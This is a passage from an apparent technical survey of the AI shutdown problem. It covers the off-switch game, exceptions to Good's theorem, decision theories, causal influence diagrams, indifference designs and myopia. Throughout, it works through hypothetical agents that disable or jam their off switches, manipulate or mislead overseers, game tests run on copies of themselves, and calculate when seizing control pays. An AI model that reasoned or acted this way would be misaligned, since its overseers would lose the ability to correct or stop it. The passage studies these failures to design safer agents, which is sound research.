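Neth distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning her answer while keeping the final say. With an error rate of 2%, deferring is worth 39.68, less than the 40 that Rob gets by booking. Learning her answer would be worth exactly 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. A refusal would make Rob 84% sure that she disliked the hotel, but booking would still be worth about 2.8, because it gains 45 on average if she likes the hotel and loses only 5 if she doesn't.

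Neth accepts that a robot ought to overrule a person who is probably mistaken, provided the robot's prior, its initial probability distribution over what people want, is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to protect people when designers can't specify those wants correctly, and specifying a correct prior over them is presumably just as hard. Building a robot that assumes people never mislead it doesn't help either, because such a poor model of people would make it bad at many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

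Designers could strengthen the robot's reason to defer by making it less certain about what people want, but this makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a designer who builds a robot for an unknown customer, and find that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the evidence justifies. The loss from extra uncertainty is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

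### Wrong priors and agents that have finished learning

Suppose the hotel is really worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, but a programming error makes Rob certain that it is worth between 10 and 110. Rob expects 60 from booking. It is sure that Alice would like the hotel, so it would treat a refusal as a mistake. If she errs 1% of the time, Rob expects only 59.4 from asking, so it books without asking. Over the true range, booking is worth 10 on average and asking is worth 17.74.

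The AI with a sign error in Carey's example has the same problem. It values the risky act at either 2 or 54 and the safe act at 1, so no advice could change its choice. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which is computationally intractable. In 2017, Milli and colleagues proposed a partial check in which the robot obeys people for a fixed number of steps and then tests whether its model predicts their instructions. Carey replies that a robot protected against some kinds of error remains incorrigible when it has another kind.

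Even with a correct prior, the robot's incentive to defer falls to zero as it runs out of things to learn from people and its uncertainty disappears. A robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only to a perfectly rational human. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with another source might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself.

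Suppose the less confident Rob could read Alice's diary and learn exactly what the hotel is worth to her. It would then book only when she would like the hotel. Booking this way is worth 18, the same as asking an Alice who never errs. If she errs 1% of the time, asking is worth 17.74, so Rob does better to disable the switch and read the diary.

Rob still ends up doing what Alice wants if its prior is right. But a robot that interprets years of evidence through a mistaken model can become certain of the wrong answer and stop deferring when people most need the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a robot that knew a person's preferences perfectly could make a disastrous choice if it lacked some fact that she had.

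### When each side has private information

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study what happens when the robot and the human each see only part of the situation. In their example, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the robot knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

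| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from the question. She refuses on version 1.0, where the average payoff is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. She still refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0, and the expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best arrangement therefore has the robot bypass its switch half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and the robot's payoff is the same as hers.

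Garber and colleagues prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the robot defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, if the human can read only the first digit, the robot does best by always asking, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can read the whole number, the expected payoff can reach 4/3, but only if the robot runs one of the two types of code without asking.

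Letting the robot report everything it has seen would solve the problem. In the first example, the human would then approve only the two compatible combinations, for a payoff of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the robot could always defer. But when the robot can send only a limited set of messages, more communication can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which adding one possible message changes the robot from always deferring to almost never deferring. They also consider a human who ignores what the robot's decision to ask implies about its information. More information can lead such a human to make worse decisions, so the robot may have a reason to keep her less informed.

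In all these games the robot bypasses its switch for the human's benefit. But a robot with a wrong prior would look the same to overseers when it bypassed its switch, so if they accept bypassing that benefits the human, they make the mistaken kind harder to detect.

### Good's theorem and its exceptions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result with a theorem in decision theory, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967, that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, found that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. If e is what the agent might observe and a is an act, the two options are worth:

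- Choose now: max over a of Σ P(e) × E[U | e, a]
- Look first: Σ P(e) × max over a of E[U | e, a]

The formulas differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. An agent that looks can choose the best act for each observation or the same act every time, so it can't do worse than an agent that doesn't look.

Deferring to a perfectly rational human is even simpler to justify, because deferring is at least as good as acting or switching off, whatever U turns out to be. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow defend a principle that fits this case better than Good's theorem. They argue that a rational agent will make its act depend on the true answer to a question whenever it can do so without giving anything up, even if it never learns the answer. A rational human with an off switch makes the robot's act depend on whether its plan is good. Most of the exceptions to Good's theorem therefore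 matter only when the human can err, or when the robot listens to her and then decides for itself.

The case for gathering information before acting assumes that gathering it does not change the payoffs. Pruss (2026) imagines someone who will be able to bet that a car has more than ten gallons of fuel. Starting the car to read the gauge burns some fuel and makes the bet less favourable. Asking Alice about a hotel could likewise change what she wants. Neth worries that a robot might have an incentive to change her preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. The robot in the off-switch game cannot do this, but a real system that describes its plans in words could manipulate her in this way.

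The agent must also trust itself to learn correctly. Skyrms mentions Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to make him stop believing that the rocks are dangerous, and so arranges beforehand not to act on his changed belief. An agent that expected human correction to mislead it in this way would have a reason to block it. Neth argues that an advanced AI should give some probability to updating its beliefs wrongly, because exact updating is computationally intractable and any physical system can malfunction. If that probability is above zero, however small, there is some situation in which the agent maximises expected utility by refusing free information.

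Another exception arises when observation is inexact. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points to one of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59, and an observer who can locate the hand only to within one position. She may bet 60 cents that the number is odd, or that it is even, and gets $1 back if she is right. Before looking, neither bet is worth taking. If the hand is at 53, a glance tells her only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so she bets on even and loses. The same happens at every position, so she knows beforehand that looking will lead her to a losing bet. Some philosophers dispute this account of her evidence, but an agent that can read people's reactions only roughly might face a similar problem.

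Agents that avoid risk can also refuse information. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility, an agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the probability of doing at least that well. If the function squares the probability, the agent is cautious. Suppose such an agent runs a cooling system that stops if a human switches the agent off. Staying on is worth 0. Shutdown is worth 10 if nobody needs the cooling and −10 if somebody does. The probability that nobody needs it is 0.4, and the human is right 80% of the time.

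- An agent that maximises expected utility values deferring at 0.32 × 10 − 0.12 × 10 = 2, so it defers.
- The cautious agent values deferring at −10 + 0.88² × 10 + 0.32² × 10 ≈ −1.2, so it runs on without asking.

The cautious agent would refuse even advice it was free to ignore, because it knows it would follow the advice. It would still defer to a human who never erred, since deferring would then be worth 0.4² × 10 = 1.6. In Good's proof, the agent chooses the best act for each observation separately, whereas the cautious agent also dislikes variation in outcomes across observations. Ahmed and Salow compare it to a government that cares about inequality and so may not want to give each state the tax system that is best for that state alone.

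*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that Good's theorem also fails under plausible theories for agents with imprecise probabilities, who use a range of probabilities where the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose a plan is equally likely to be worth 12 or −10, so acting has an expected value of 1. A human knows which it is, but she may misread the question and give the opposite answer, and the agent can't say how likely that is. After either answer, the agent's probability that the plan is good ranges from 0 to 1. If it judges options by their worst expected value over this range, it drops the plan whatever she answers. Because it foresees this, it prefers to act without asking.

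### EDT, CDT and the decision to ask

Good's proof uses the same probabilities whether or not the agent looks. Under EDT they can differ, because the decision to look can be evidence. Skyrms, citing a 1980 paper by Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz, illustrates the failure with Newcomb's problem, where an EDT agent declines a free look into the opaque box. The agent expects that it would take both boxes after looking, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

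The same reasoning can lead an EDT agent to bypass a perfectly rational human. Suppose, for illustration, that a good plan pays 10 and a bad one −10. Overseers predict whether an agent will ask for approval, and they give riskier work to the agents they expect to ask, because a human will check it. The plan is therefore good with probability 0.8 given that the agent acts without asking, and 0.5 given that it asks. An EDT agent calculates:

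- Act: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6
- Ask: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

It acts without asking. A CDT agent gives the plan a fixed probability p of being good:

- Act: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10
- Ask: 10p

Asking is better by 10(1 − p), so the CDT agent asks for any p below 1.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) explains why the EDT agent's reasoning is attractive. It seems natural to estimate an act's utility by considering only the worlds in which the agent performs it, and agents that act without asking do get more utility here on average. But acting doesn't improve the agent's existing plan. One in five of the plans it carries out is bad, and the human would have stopped all of the bad ones.

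As in the earlier test of the agent's copy, an FDT agent chooses what EDT recommends only if the overseers ran its decision procedure. An EDT agent that knows its own motives may choose what CDT recommends.

The overseers can change the EDT agent's choice by changing how they assign work. If a plan is good with probability 0.5 given asking, the agent asks when the probability given acting is below 0.75. If the overseers reversed their policy, so that plans were good with probability 0.8 given asking and 0.5 given acting, the agent would ask even a human who was wrong 35% of the time, because asking would be worth 4.5 and acting 0. A CDT agent with p = 0.7 would compare 3.5 for asking with 4 for acting and bypass that human. Giving the riskiest work to the agents most likely to ask gives an EDT agent a reason not to ask, even though the policy seems cautious.

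Skyrms shows that Good's theorem holds for CDT as long as the information is free and tells the agent only about the state of the world. However, *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) finds an exception when looking at the information is a symptom of something it doesn't cause. Suppose, with the same payoffs, that a CDT agent thinks its plan is good with probability 0.7, so acting now is worth 4. It can first consult a human who is right 60% of the time and then decide for itself. But given that an agent consults, its plan is good with probability only 0.3.

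The agent foresees that if it consults the human, it will take its own choice to consult as evidence against the plan. Even approval would then raise the probability that the plan is good to only 0.39, so the agent would drop the plan whatever the human said. At its present probability of 0.7, the agent expects that dropping the plan would lose 4 and gain nothing, so it refuses the free consultation. Maher proves that CDT never recommends against free observations if the agent can control its future choices. Here, an agent that could bind itself to carry on regardless would lose nothing by consulting. The ratification rule would also permit consulting, because if the agent supposes that it has chosen to consult, consulting and then dropping the plan is worth 0, while acting at once would have been worth −4.

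This problem doesn't arise in the original off-switch game, because once the agent defers, the human decides and the agent's later beliefs have no effect. So if the human rarely errs, a designer using a CDT agent has a further reason to let the human make the final decision rather than only advise.

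## Drawing causal diagrams to find incentives and compare designs

In the examples of the arm that pressed the button and the guarded fuse box, an agent could gain by interfering with its own shutdown. Designers had to think of each possibility before they could guard against it. A causal influence diagram makes the search for such incentives more systematic. It is a graph of what affects what in a situation, including the agent's decisions and utilities, and a designer can find many of the agent's incentives by following the arrows.

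### Nodes, arrows and the path test

Rectangles in the diagram stand for decisions, octagons for utilities, and circles for everything else. An arrow from one thing to another means that the first directly affects the second, but a dotted arrow into a decision means that the agent knows the first thing when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a person should eat. The utility is the person's fitness, and arrows run to it from the recommendation and from the person's physical activity. The program can't observe the activity, but it knows the person's step count, which the activity affects. The diagram therefore has an arrow from activity to step count and a dotted arrow from step count to the recommendation.

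An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it can gain utility by influencing that variable through its decision. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) define this precisely in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They compare the expected utility of the agent's best act with the expected utility of the same act if the variable behaved as it would have done under some different act. The agent has the incentive if, for every optimal policy, the two expected utilities differ in some situation it might face.

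The parcel machine does best by jamming the switch, which yields 950 parcels. If it jammed the switch but the chance of a shutdown stayed at one in five, as if it had left the switch alone, it would expect only 0.8 × 950 = 760 parcels. The machine therefore has a control incentive over the shutdown.

A designer can look for such incentives without any numbers. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a utility. If no path leads from the decision to the variable, the agent can't change it, and if none leads from the variable to a utility, the agent gains nothing by changing it. A complete path shows only that the incentive is possible. Some sets of numbers produce it, for example those that make each variable on the path copy the one before it,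 but others may not.

Under the 2019 version of the method, an agent had an incentive over a variable if it would gain from being able to set that variable at will. Carey and colleagues point out that a chess program would then have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, though it has no way to bring that about. Under the newer test, an agent can have an incentive only over variables that its decision can affect. *MONA* (2025) applies this test to a training method that ignores rewards from later steps, and shows that the trained agent has control incentives over its present state but not over later ones.

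A designer can remove an incentive by removing the path in the diagram that creates it. Suppose a program chooses posts for a website and gets utility for clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks, so the program has a control incentive over her opinions. Carey and colleagues would remove this path by scoring the program on the clicks predicted from her original opinions.

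Holtman works through a case in a comment on *counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021). The program picks a series of five posts, and the user leaves the site as soon as she declines to click on one. She clicks on a cat post with probability 0.5. She clicks on a first panda post with probability only 0.4, but reading it makes her so fond of pandas that she clicks on all the others. The expected numbers of clicks are:

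| | Five cat posts | Five panda posts |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 0.97 | 2.00 |
| Clicks predicted from her original opinions | 0.97 | 0.66 |

A program that maximises actual clicks shows her pandas, but one that maximises the predicted clicks shows her cats, because changing her mind would not increase that predicted number.

### Which arrows the indifferent designs remove

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, draw the off-switch problem as a chain:

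first act → press → second act → shutdown → utility

The first act can also affect utility directly, through the work it gets done. Shutdown has its own node because an agent may be unable to shut down fully even if it tries, for example if its first act was to build forklifts that ignore the button. The path test covers a single decision, but a designer can use it by fixing in advance how the agent will respond to a press, so that the first act is the only decision left. For an ordinary agent, the path from the first act to utility runs through the press, so the agent can have a control incentive over the press.

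Causal indifference removes the arrow from the first act to the press, as far as the agent's score is concerned. The real press still determines what the agent does. But the score comes from a second chain, which starts with an imagined press that the designers set from outside:

imagined press → second act → shutdown → utility

The first act can still raise the score by getting work done or preparing for shutdown. No path to the score runs through the real press, so the agent has no control incentive over it.

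Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference in the same way, with the imagined press fixed at "no press". This makes the design look safer than it is, because utility indifference conditions on there being no press, and that conditioning made the arm worth building in the coin example. The diagram is accurate only if nothing besides the agent's act affects both the press and the work. This is rarely true, since people usually press a button because of how the work is going.

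The fuse box appears in a diagram as a path that causal indifference leaves in place:

first act → operators' wishes → power cut → shutdown → utility

A designer who had left out the power supply would have missed this path and approved the design. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of analysis descriptive because it shows what an agent has reason to do given a causal graph. Holtman prefers to say that removing a path suppresses an incentive, since other paths may remain.

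### Removing paths in general

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn the removal of paths into a general method. The designer first identifies a delicate part of the world, one that is hard to write a reward for and that an agent could easily harm by influencing it on purpose. People's political beliefs are an example. The agent then maximises a path-specific objective, which leaves out whatever its act achieves by way of the delicate part:

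score of a = expected utility of a, with Z as it would have been under ā

Here Z is the delicate part and ā is a default act. The designers can work out Z from a default policy they trust, from a forecast of how Z would normally develop, or by assuming that Z does not change. Carey and Everitt classify causal indifference as a special case in which the press is the delicate part.

In one example, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round yields a reward of 1. The short way yields 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the robot could push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her in and collects 10. If we instead score the robot's plans as if she stays on the path, pushing her gains nothing, so the robot goes the long way. It still takes the short way if it sees that she has fallen in by accident. Similarly, an agent with an off switch should respond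 to a press without trying to cause one. But this objective also gives the robot no reason to help her out of the water.

When an agent makes several decisions in a row, designers generally can't measure these path-specific effects by experiment. They need a simulation or further assumptions about how the world would have developed.

### Influence without an incentive

An agent can affect people without having any incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues therefore also require the delicate part to be stable, meaning that acts not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it.

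They tested their method in a simulation where neural networks recommended ten types of article to ten types of user, and users became more interested in whatever they saw. Networks trained on a path-specific objective changed users' preferences more slowly than ordinary ones, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. But removing the incentive did not protect users from drifting preferences, because this environment was not stable. Even random recommendations changed preferences a little, and accurate ones changed them faster because an accurate network keeps showing people the same topics.

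Armstrong and Gorman describe a more troubling case, a program that chooses opponents for players of a mobile game. It matches a new player with a stronger one who carries an expensive, flashy sword. She loses, blames the sword and buys one. Suppose the designers score the program only on the purchases predicted from her original opinion of swords. This would work if the match affected predicted purchases only through her opinion of swords, but she also learns about the game from the match. If what she learns is correlated with her change of opinion, the program may choose opponents just as it would if it were trying to change her opinion.

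In reply, the researchers behind the path test agreed that an agent may influence a variable over which it has no control incentive. They renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear. Later work also defines a broader concept, the impact incentive, which includes influence that is only a side effect.

An off switch can fail in the same way. Suppose the parcel machine writes a daily report for its operators, and it can sort 3 more parcels if it leaves the smudged labels out of the report. The operators then don't press the button on days when they would have wanted to. Under causal indifference, the machine gains nothing from the missed presses, but it still gains the 3 parcels, so it writes the misleading report.

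Carey and Everitt give a counterexample with the same structure. The human is equally likely to want the agent running or shut down, and the agent gets a little extra reward for manipulating her, whatever she then asks for. Agents with either utility indifference or causal indifference manipulate her and then obey her. Sometimes she wants the agent shut down but doesn't ask for it, an outcome worth −4 to her. On average she gets −1/4, which is worse than the 0 she would get by shutting the agent down every time.

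### Three conditions for human control

Since removing incentives is not enough, Carey and Everitt define control by how the agent behaves and how things turn out for the human. Their main example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can steer the conversation so that its user doesn't ask it to stop. If she does ask, it can open a new chat window and carry on. They propose three conditions:

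- Obedience: the agent and its subagents are certain to shut down if somebody sets the request to "shut down", or P(shutdown | do(press)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she would be better off with the agent shut down.
- Caution: shutting the agent down would not leave the human below a neutral level of utility on average, or E[U | do(shutdown)] ≥ 0.

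Here U is the human's utility, not the agent's. An agent is called shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the human is vigilant. Vigilance describes the human, but it also depends on the agent, which can inform or mislead her.

Suppose, for illustration, that talking to the chatbot is worth 10 to half its users and −20 to the rest, and that stopping is worth 0. If all three conditions hold, the second group ask it to stop and it stops, so the average is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Each condition prevents a different failure:

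- Without obedience, the chatbot ignores their requests, and the average is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5.
- Without vigilance, it talks them out of asking, and the average is again −5.
- Without caution, it might keep the only copies of a user's files and lose them when it stops, which makes stopping worth −25. Even a vigilant user who dislikes talking to it then lets it run, because −20 is better than −25. The average is −5 once more.

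Together the conditions guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0 (Proposition 6). The proof is split into cases by what the human might know when she decides whether to ask the agent to stop. In some cases she expects to do at least as well as she would under a shutdown. In all the others, she asks (by vigilance) and the agent stops (by obedience), so she gets exactly what a shutdown brings. On average, she therefore does at least as well as under a shutdown, which by caution is worth at least 0.

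Obedience and vigilance also protect a human who changes her mind. Carey and Everitt build on the alignment researcher Alexander Turner's idea of non-obstruction. An agent is non-obstructive under a change in what the human wants, and in how she behaves as a result, if she would still do at least as well with the agent as if it were shut down. Theorem 14 states that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every such change that leaves the human vigilant.

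The proof of Proposition 6 already covers one direction. For the other direction, suppose the agent would ignore some request, however unlikely. We can then imagine a human who makes that request and minds being ignored so much that she would have been better off with a shutdown. A similar argument applies to a lapse in vigilance, so the conditions have to hold with certainty. The theorem does not involve caution, because it compares the outcome with a shutdown, and an incautious agent may have made shutdown worse.

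An agent can also do what is best for people without obeying them. For example, the chatbot could manipulate its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and then do the opposite of what they ask, so that it shuts down exactly when it should. Carey and Everitt call such an agent shutdown aligned and prove that, if it is also cautious, it too guarantees the human at least 0. But if its user comes to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot in their example leaves her with −1, when shutting it down would have left her with 0.

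Shutdown instructability doesn't rule out every kind of manipulation, because it concerns behaviour and results, not intentions. Carey and Everitt imagine an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human might let it continue because she benefits overall.

### Four designs compared

Carey and Everitt use these conditions to compare three earlier designs with their own. The earlier one that learns preferences is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game. Their own design, constrained optimisation, maximises the task reward among policies that meet all three conditions.

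| Design | Assumptions | Result | Counterexample or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference (Proposition 16) | Planning as if no press will come keeps the human vigilant and the agent able to obey. A press and its absence are both always possible. Shutdown is never worse than neutral on average. | Caution, vigilance, and obedience to the requests that people actually make | Manipulation that brings extra reward leaves the human with −1/4 |
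| Causal indifference (Proposition 17) | Maximising the score makes the agent cautious and keeps the human vigilant. At least one policy is obedient. | All three conditions | The same case, with the same result |
| Preference learning (Proposition 18) | The agent learns exactly what the human values, knows what she has observed and can shut itself down. She never requests an unnecessary shutdown. | Shutdown alignment | An agent with a wrong model of how people respond to manipulation leaves the human with −2/3 |
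| Constrained optimisation (Proposition 19) | At least one policy meets all three conditions, and the designers can tell which policies do. | All three conditions | Checking vigilance and caution requires the human's utility function |

Both indifferent designs rely mostly on the first assumption, that an agent with no reason to influence the human will leave her vigilant. This is false in the counterexample. Causal indifference satisfies the other assumptions more easily. Utility indifference requires that the agent can obey after whatever first act it chooses, which fails if it has built forklifts that ignore the button. Causal indifference requires only that one obedient policy exists, because a large enough penalty for continuing to run after the button is pressed will make the agent choose it.

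The two designs also differ in how much obedience they secure. Suppose a machine's button works only on weekdays, and nobody ever presses it at weekends. The machine obeys every request people actually make, which is all that Proposition 16 guarantees. It would fail the stricter condition in Proposition 17, and it would disobey if someone did press the button at a weekend.

In the counterexample for preference learning, the human wants one of three things. An agent that asks her honestly and does as she says gets an average utility of 2/3. Manipulating her brings slightly more utility but distorts her answer in a regular pattern, so an agent that thinks it knows the pattern manipulates her and then decodes her answer. It gets a little over 2/3 if it has the pattern right and −2/3 if it has it wrong. The honest agent gets 2/3 either way, without knowing how people respond to manipulation.

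Constrained optimisation has no such counterexample, but only because its definition includes everything the designers want. Vigilance and caution both depend on the human's true utility function. Designers want an off switch because they don't have that function. If they did, they could tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest approximations. To help people stay vigilant, AI advisers might debate a plan's merits, or designers might train the agent to explain the plan's consequences. Penalties for large or irreversible effects might promote caution. However, Theorem 14 requires certainty, so approximate vigilance is not enough.

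Obedience doesn't depend on anyone's values, but designers still have to define shutdown. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network might be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents.

### Links that only some decision theories use

An ordinary causal influence diagram treats the agent's decision as set from outside, as CDT does. In the earlier example, overseers test a copy of the agent and flag the agent if the copy disables its switch. They finish the test before the agent acts, so no arrow runs from the act to the flag, and the path test shows no control incentive over the flag. This is correct for a CDT agent, but an EDT agent leaves its switch alone because its act is evidence about the flag, and the diagram doesn't represent that evidential link.

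MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, represent such links by giving every variable an extra parent, called its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. With the minor mechanisms left out, the case of the tested copy becomes:

- decision rule → act → survival
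- decision rule → flagging mechanism → flag → survival

The second chain starts at the decision rule because the overseers ran the same rule in the copy. The three theories then differ in what they do to the graph:

- CDT uses E[U | do(act), observations]. Setting the act from outside cuts the arrow from the decision rule to the act, so the act is no longer evidence about the flag.
- EDT uses E[U | act, observations]. The act is evidence about the decision rule, and therefore about the flag.
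- FDT uses E[U | do(decision rule)]. Changing the rule changes both the act and the flag.

An EDT agent that learns it has a flag also conditions on that fact, so only the first chain still matters to it. An FDT agent doesn't condition on its observations, a property called updatelessness, so both chains still matter to it.

The arrow from the decision rule to the flagging mechanism needs some care. The overseers made the copy earlier, so physically changing the agent's rule now would not change how the copy behaved. In a purely physical graph, the agent and its copy each get their rule from the same program, and neither affects the other. FDT needs a logical kind of causation, in which changing a rule changes the result wherever that rule runs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore split FDT into two parts, updatelessness and logical causation, and combine them with the other theories to get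 six in all. Their definitions give these results for the tested copy:

| Theory | Agent doesn't know whether it has a flag | Agent knows it has a flag |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| CDT | Disables it | Disables it |
| FDT with updating | Leaves the switch alone | Disables it |
| Updateless EDT | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Updateless CDT | Disables it | Disables it |
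| FDT | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |

The last column assumes that the overseers tested what the copy does when told it has a flag. If they instead tried to predict the act itself, the flag and the act would depend on each other, so the graph would contain a loop. An agent that disabled its switch only when unflagged would then prove every prediction wrong. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by having predictions depend on the decision rule.

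If overseers flag agents according to which company trained them, the graph has arrows from the company to both the decision rule and the flag, but none from the rule to the flag. That is why the FDT agent disabled its switch in this case and the EDT agent did not. An updateless EDT agent would also leave the switch alone.

MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT when analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. As far as they can tell, the two disagree only in problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion. But flagging agents by company has the same structure as the smoking lesion, and real overseers might well do it. Updateless EDT is attractive because it needs only records of how similar agents have behaved and what happened to them. CDT needs the results of interventions, which a randomised trial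 can provide as long as the predictor can't foresee which act each agent will be assigned. Nobody has yet explained how an FDT agent could learn the effects of a logical intervention, even in principle.

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds one node for the agent's decision theory and another for its model of the world. Theories can then be compared by the average utility that would result if everyone in a population had to follow the same one, as happens when a designer puts one decision theory into every agent. In the example of the tested copy, a population of CDT agents would average 5.5 and a population of EDT agents 7.4. The node for the agent's model matters because an EDT agent that didn't know about the test would disable its switch. These averages measure how well the agents do, which may differ from what their overseers want.

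Mechanised graphs don't yet have a path test for each decision theory, which MacDermott and colleagues leave to future work. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) suggests that different notions of rationality may matter when AI agents interact with copies of themselves. For FDT, one could try starting the path at the decision rule instead of the act. In the example of the tested copy, a path then runs from the rule through the flag to survival, which suggests a control incentive that the ordinary diagram doesn't show.

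The missing path could matter even for a causally indifferent agent. Suppose overseers are more likely to cut the power to flagged agents, and nothing the agent does after the test can affect the power supply. Setting the button from outside then leaves a CDT agent no reason to interfere, but an EDT or FDT agent would still have a reason to choose whatever act or rule goes with being unflagged.

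## Limiting what the agent takes into account: myopic agents

Myopia is a broader restriction than a path-specific objective, which leaves one delicate part of the world out of an agent's score. A myopic agent ignores a whole class of effects, such as everything after a time limit or everything its actions cause through other agents. If it gives no weight to its future, it has less reason to avoid being switched off.

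### Discounting the future

The usual way to make an agent care less about later rewards is a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. A reward one step away counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps away γ² times as much, and so on. Suppose an agent earns a reward r at every step while it runs. Resisting shutdown lowers its reward now by c and raises its chance of running from the next step onwards by Δ. The rewards from the next step onwards are worth r(γ + γ² + ...) = rγ/(1 − γ), so resisting pays when

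Δ × rγ/(1 − γ) > c

If r = 1, Δ = 0.3 and c = 1, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 by resisting, which is more than c, so it resists. With a discount factor of 0.5, it would gain only 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, which is less than c, so it leaves the switch alone. The agent switches from one choice to the other at a discount factor of about 0.77.

The impatient agent would still resist if resisting reduced its reward by only 0.2. Its impatience also makes it less useful. If a repair lowers the reward by 1 now and raises it by 0.3 at every later step, the later gains are worth the same 0.3γ/(1 − γ), so an agent too impatient to resist is also too impatient to make the repair.

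Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, does a similar calculation for an agent that risks shutdown at every step with probability p. With a reward of 1 per step, removing human control immediately is worth γ/(1 − γ) − C, where C is the penalty for doing so, and never removing it is worth 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)). If γ is 0.99 and p is 1%, the values are 99 − C and about 50, so the agent seizes control if C is below about 49. The agent also loses one step's reward while it takes over, so Saklakov's formulas imply that even if C is zero, a takeover is worthwhile only if γ exceeds 1/(1 + √p), or about 0.91 when p is 1%.

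An agent is most myopic when its discount factor is zero, because it then counts only the reward of the present step. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes Thornley's theorem that, under certain assumptions, an agent reliably prevents its off switch from being pressed if it prefers its prospects without a press. An agent that counts only the present step has no such preference, provided the press takes effect after that step.

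That proviso depends on how long a step lasts. The parcel machine plans for only one day, but it still jams its switch because the shutdown would come before that day's sorting. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021), Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger object that nobody knows how to choose the time limit. The agent may be too stupid to be useful if the limit is too short, or have time to deceive people if it is too long.

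Designers can supply some of the missing foresight. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) builds on MONA, the training method that ignores rewards from later steps and makes up for this with an overseer's far-sighted approval. An overseer who expects the repair to be useful later can reward it immediately. But the agent's behaviour then depends on how good the overseer's judgement is, and the agent can gain immediately by influencing the overseer. *Open Problems with Myopia* describes a hypothetical agent that plans to write a novel full of pro-AI propaganda. A supervisor who reads the propaganda may be persuaded by it, while one who doesn't is less able to predict the novel's effects.

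### Why an agent might favour its later selves

*Open Problems with Myopia* tests limits on how far ahead an agent looks, using a button unrelated to shutdown. An agent that pushes the button gets a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that counts only reward from the present episode should push it. Not pushing it represents deception, in which an agent gives up reward now to get more later.

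A CDT agent treats its predecessor's choice as settled. If p is the probability that the predecessor pushed the button, pushing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10p, so the agent pushes. An EDT agent takes its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor did. If the two almost always choose alike, pushing is worth about 1 − 10 = −9 and refraining about 0, so the agent refrains even though it gives no weight to the future. It refrains whenever the probability that its predecessor pushed is more than 0.1 higher given that it pushes than given that it refrains, so even a weak correlation can be enough. An FDT agent also refrains, by the same reasoning that led simultaneous copies to resist together.

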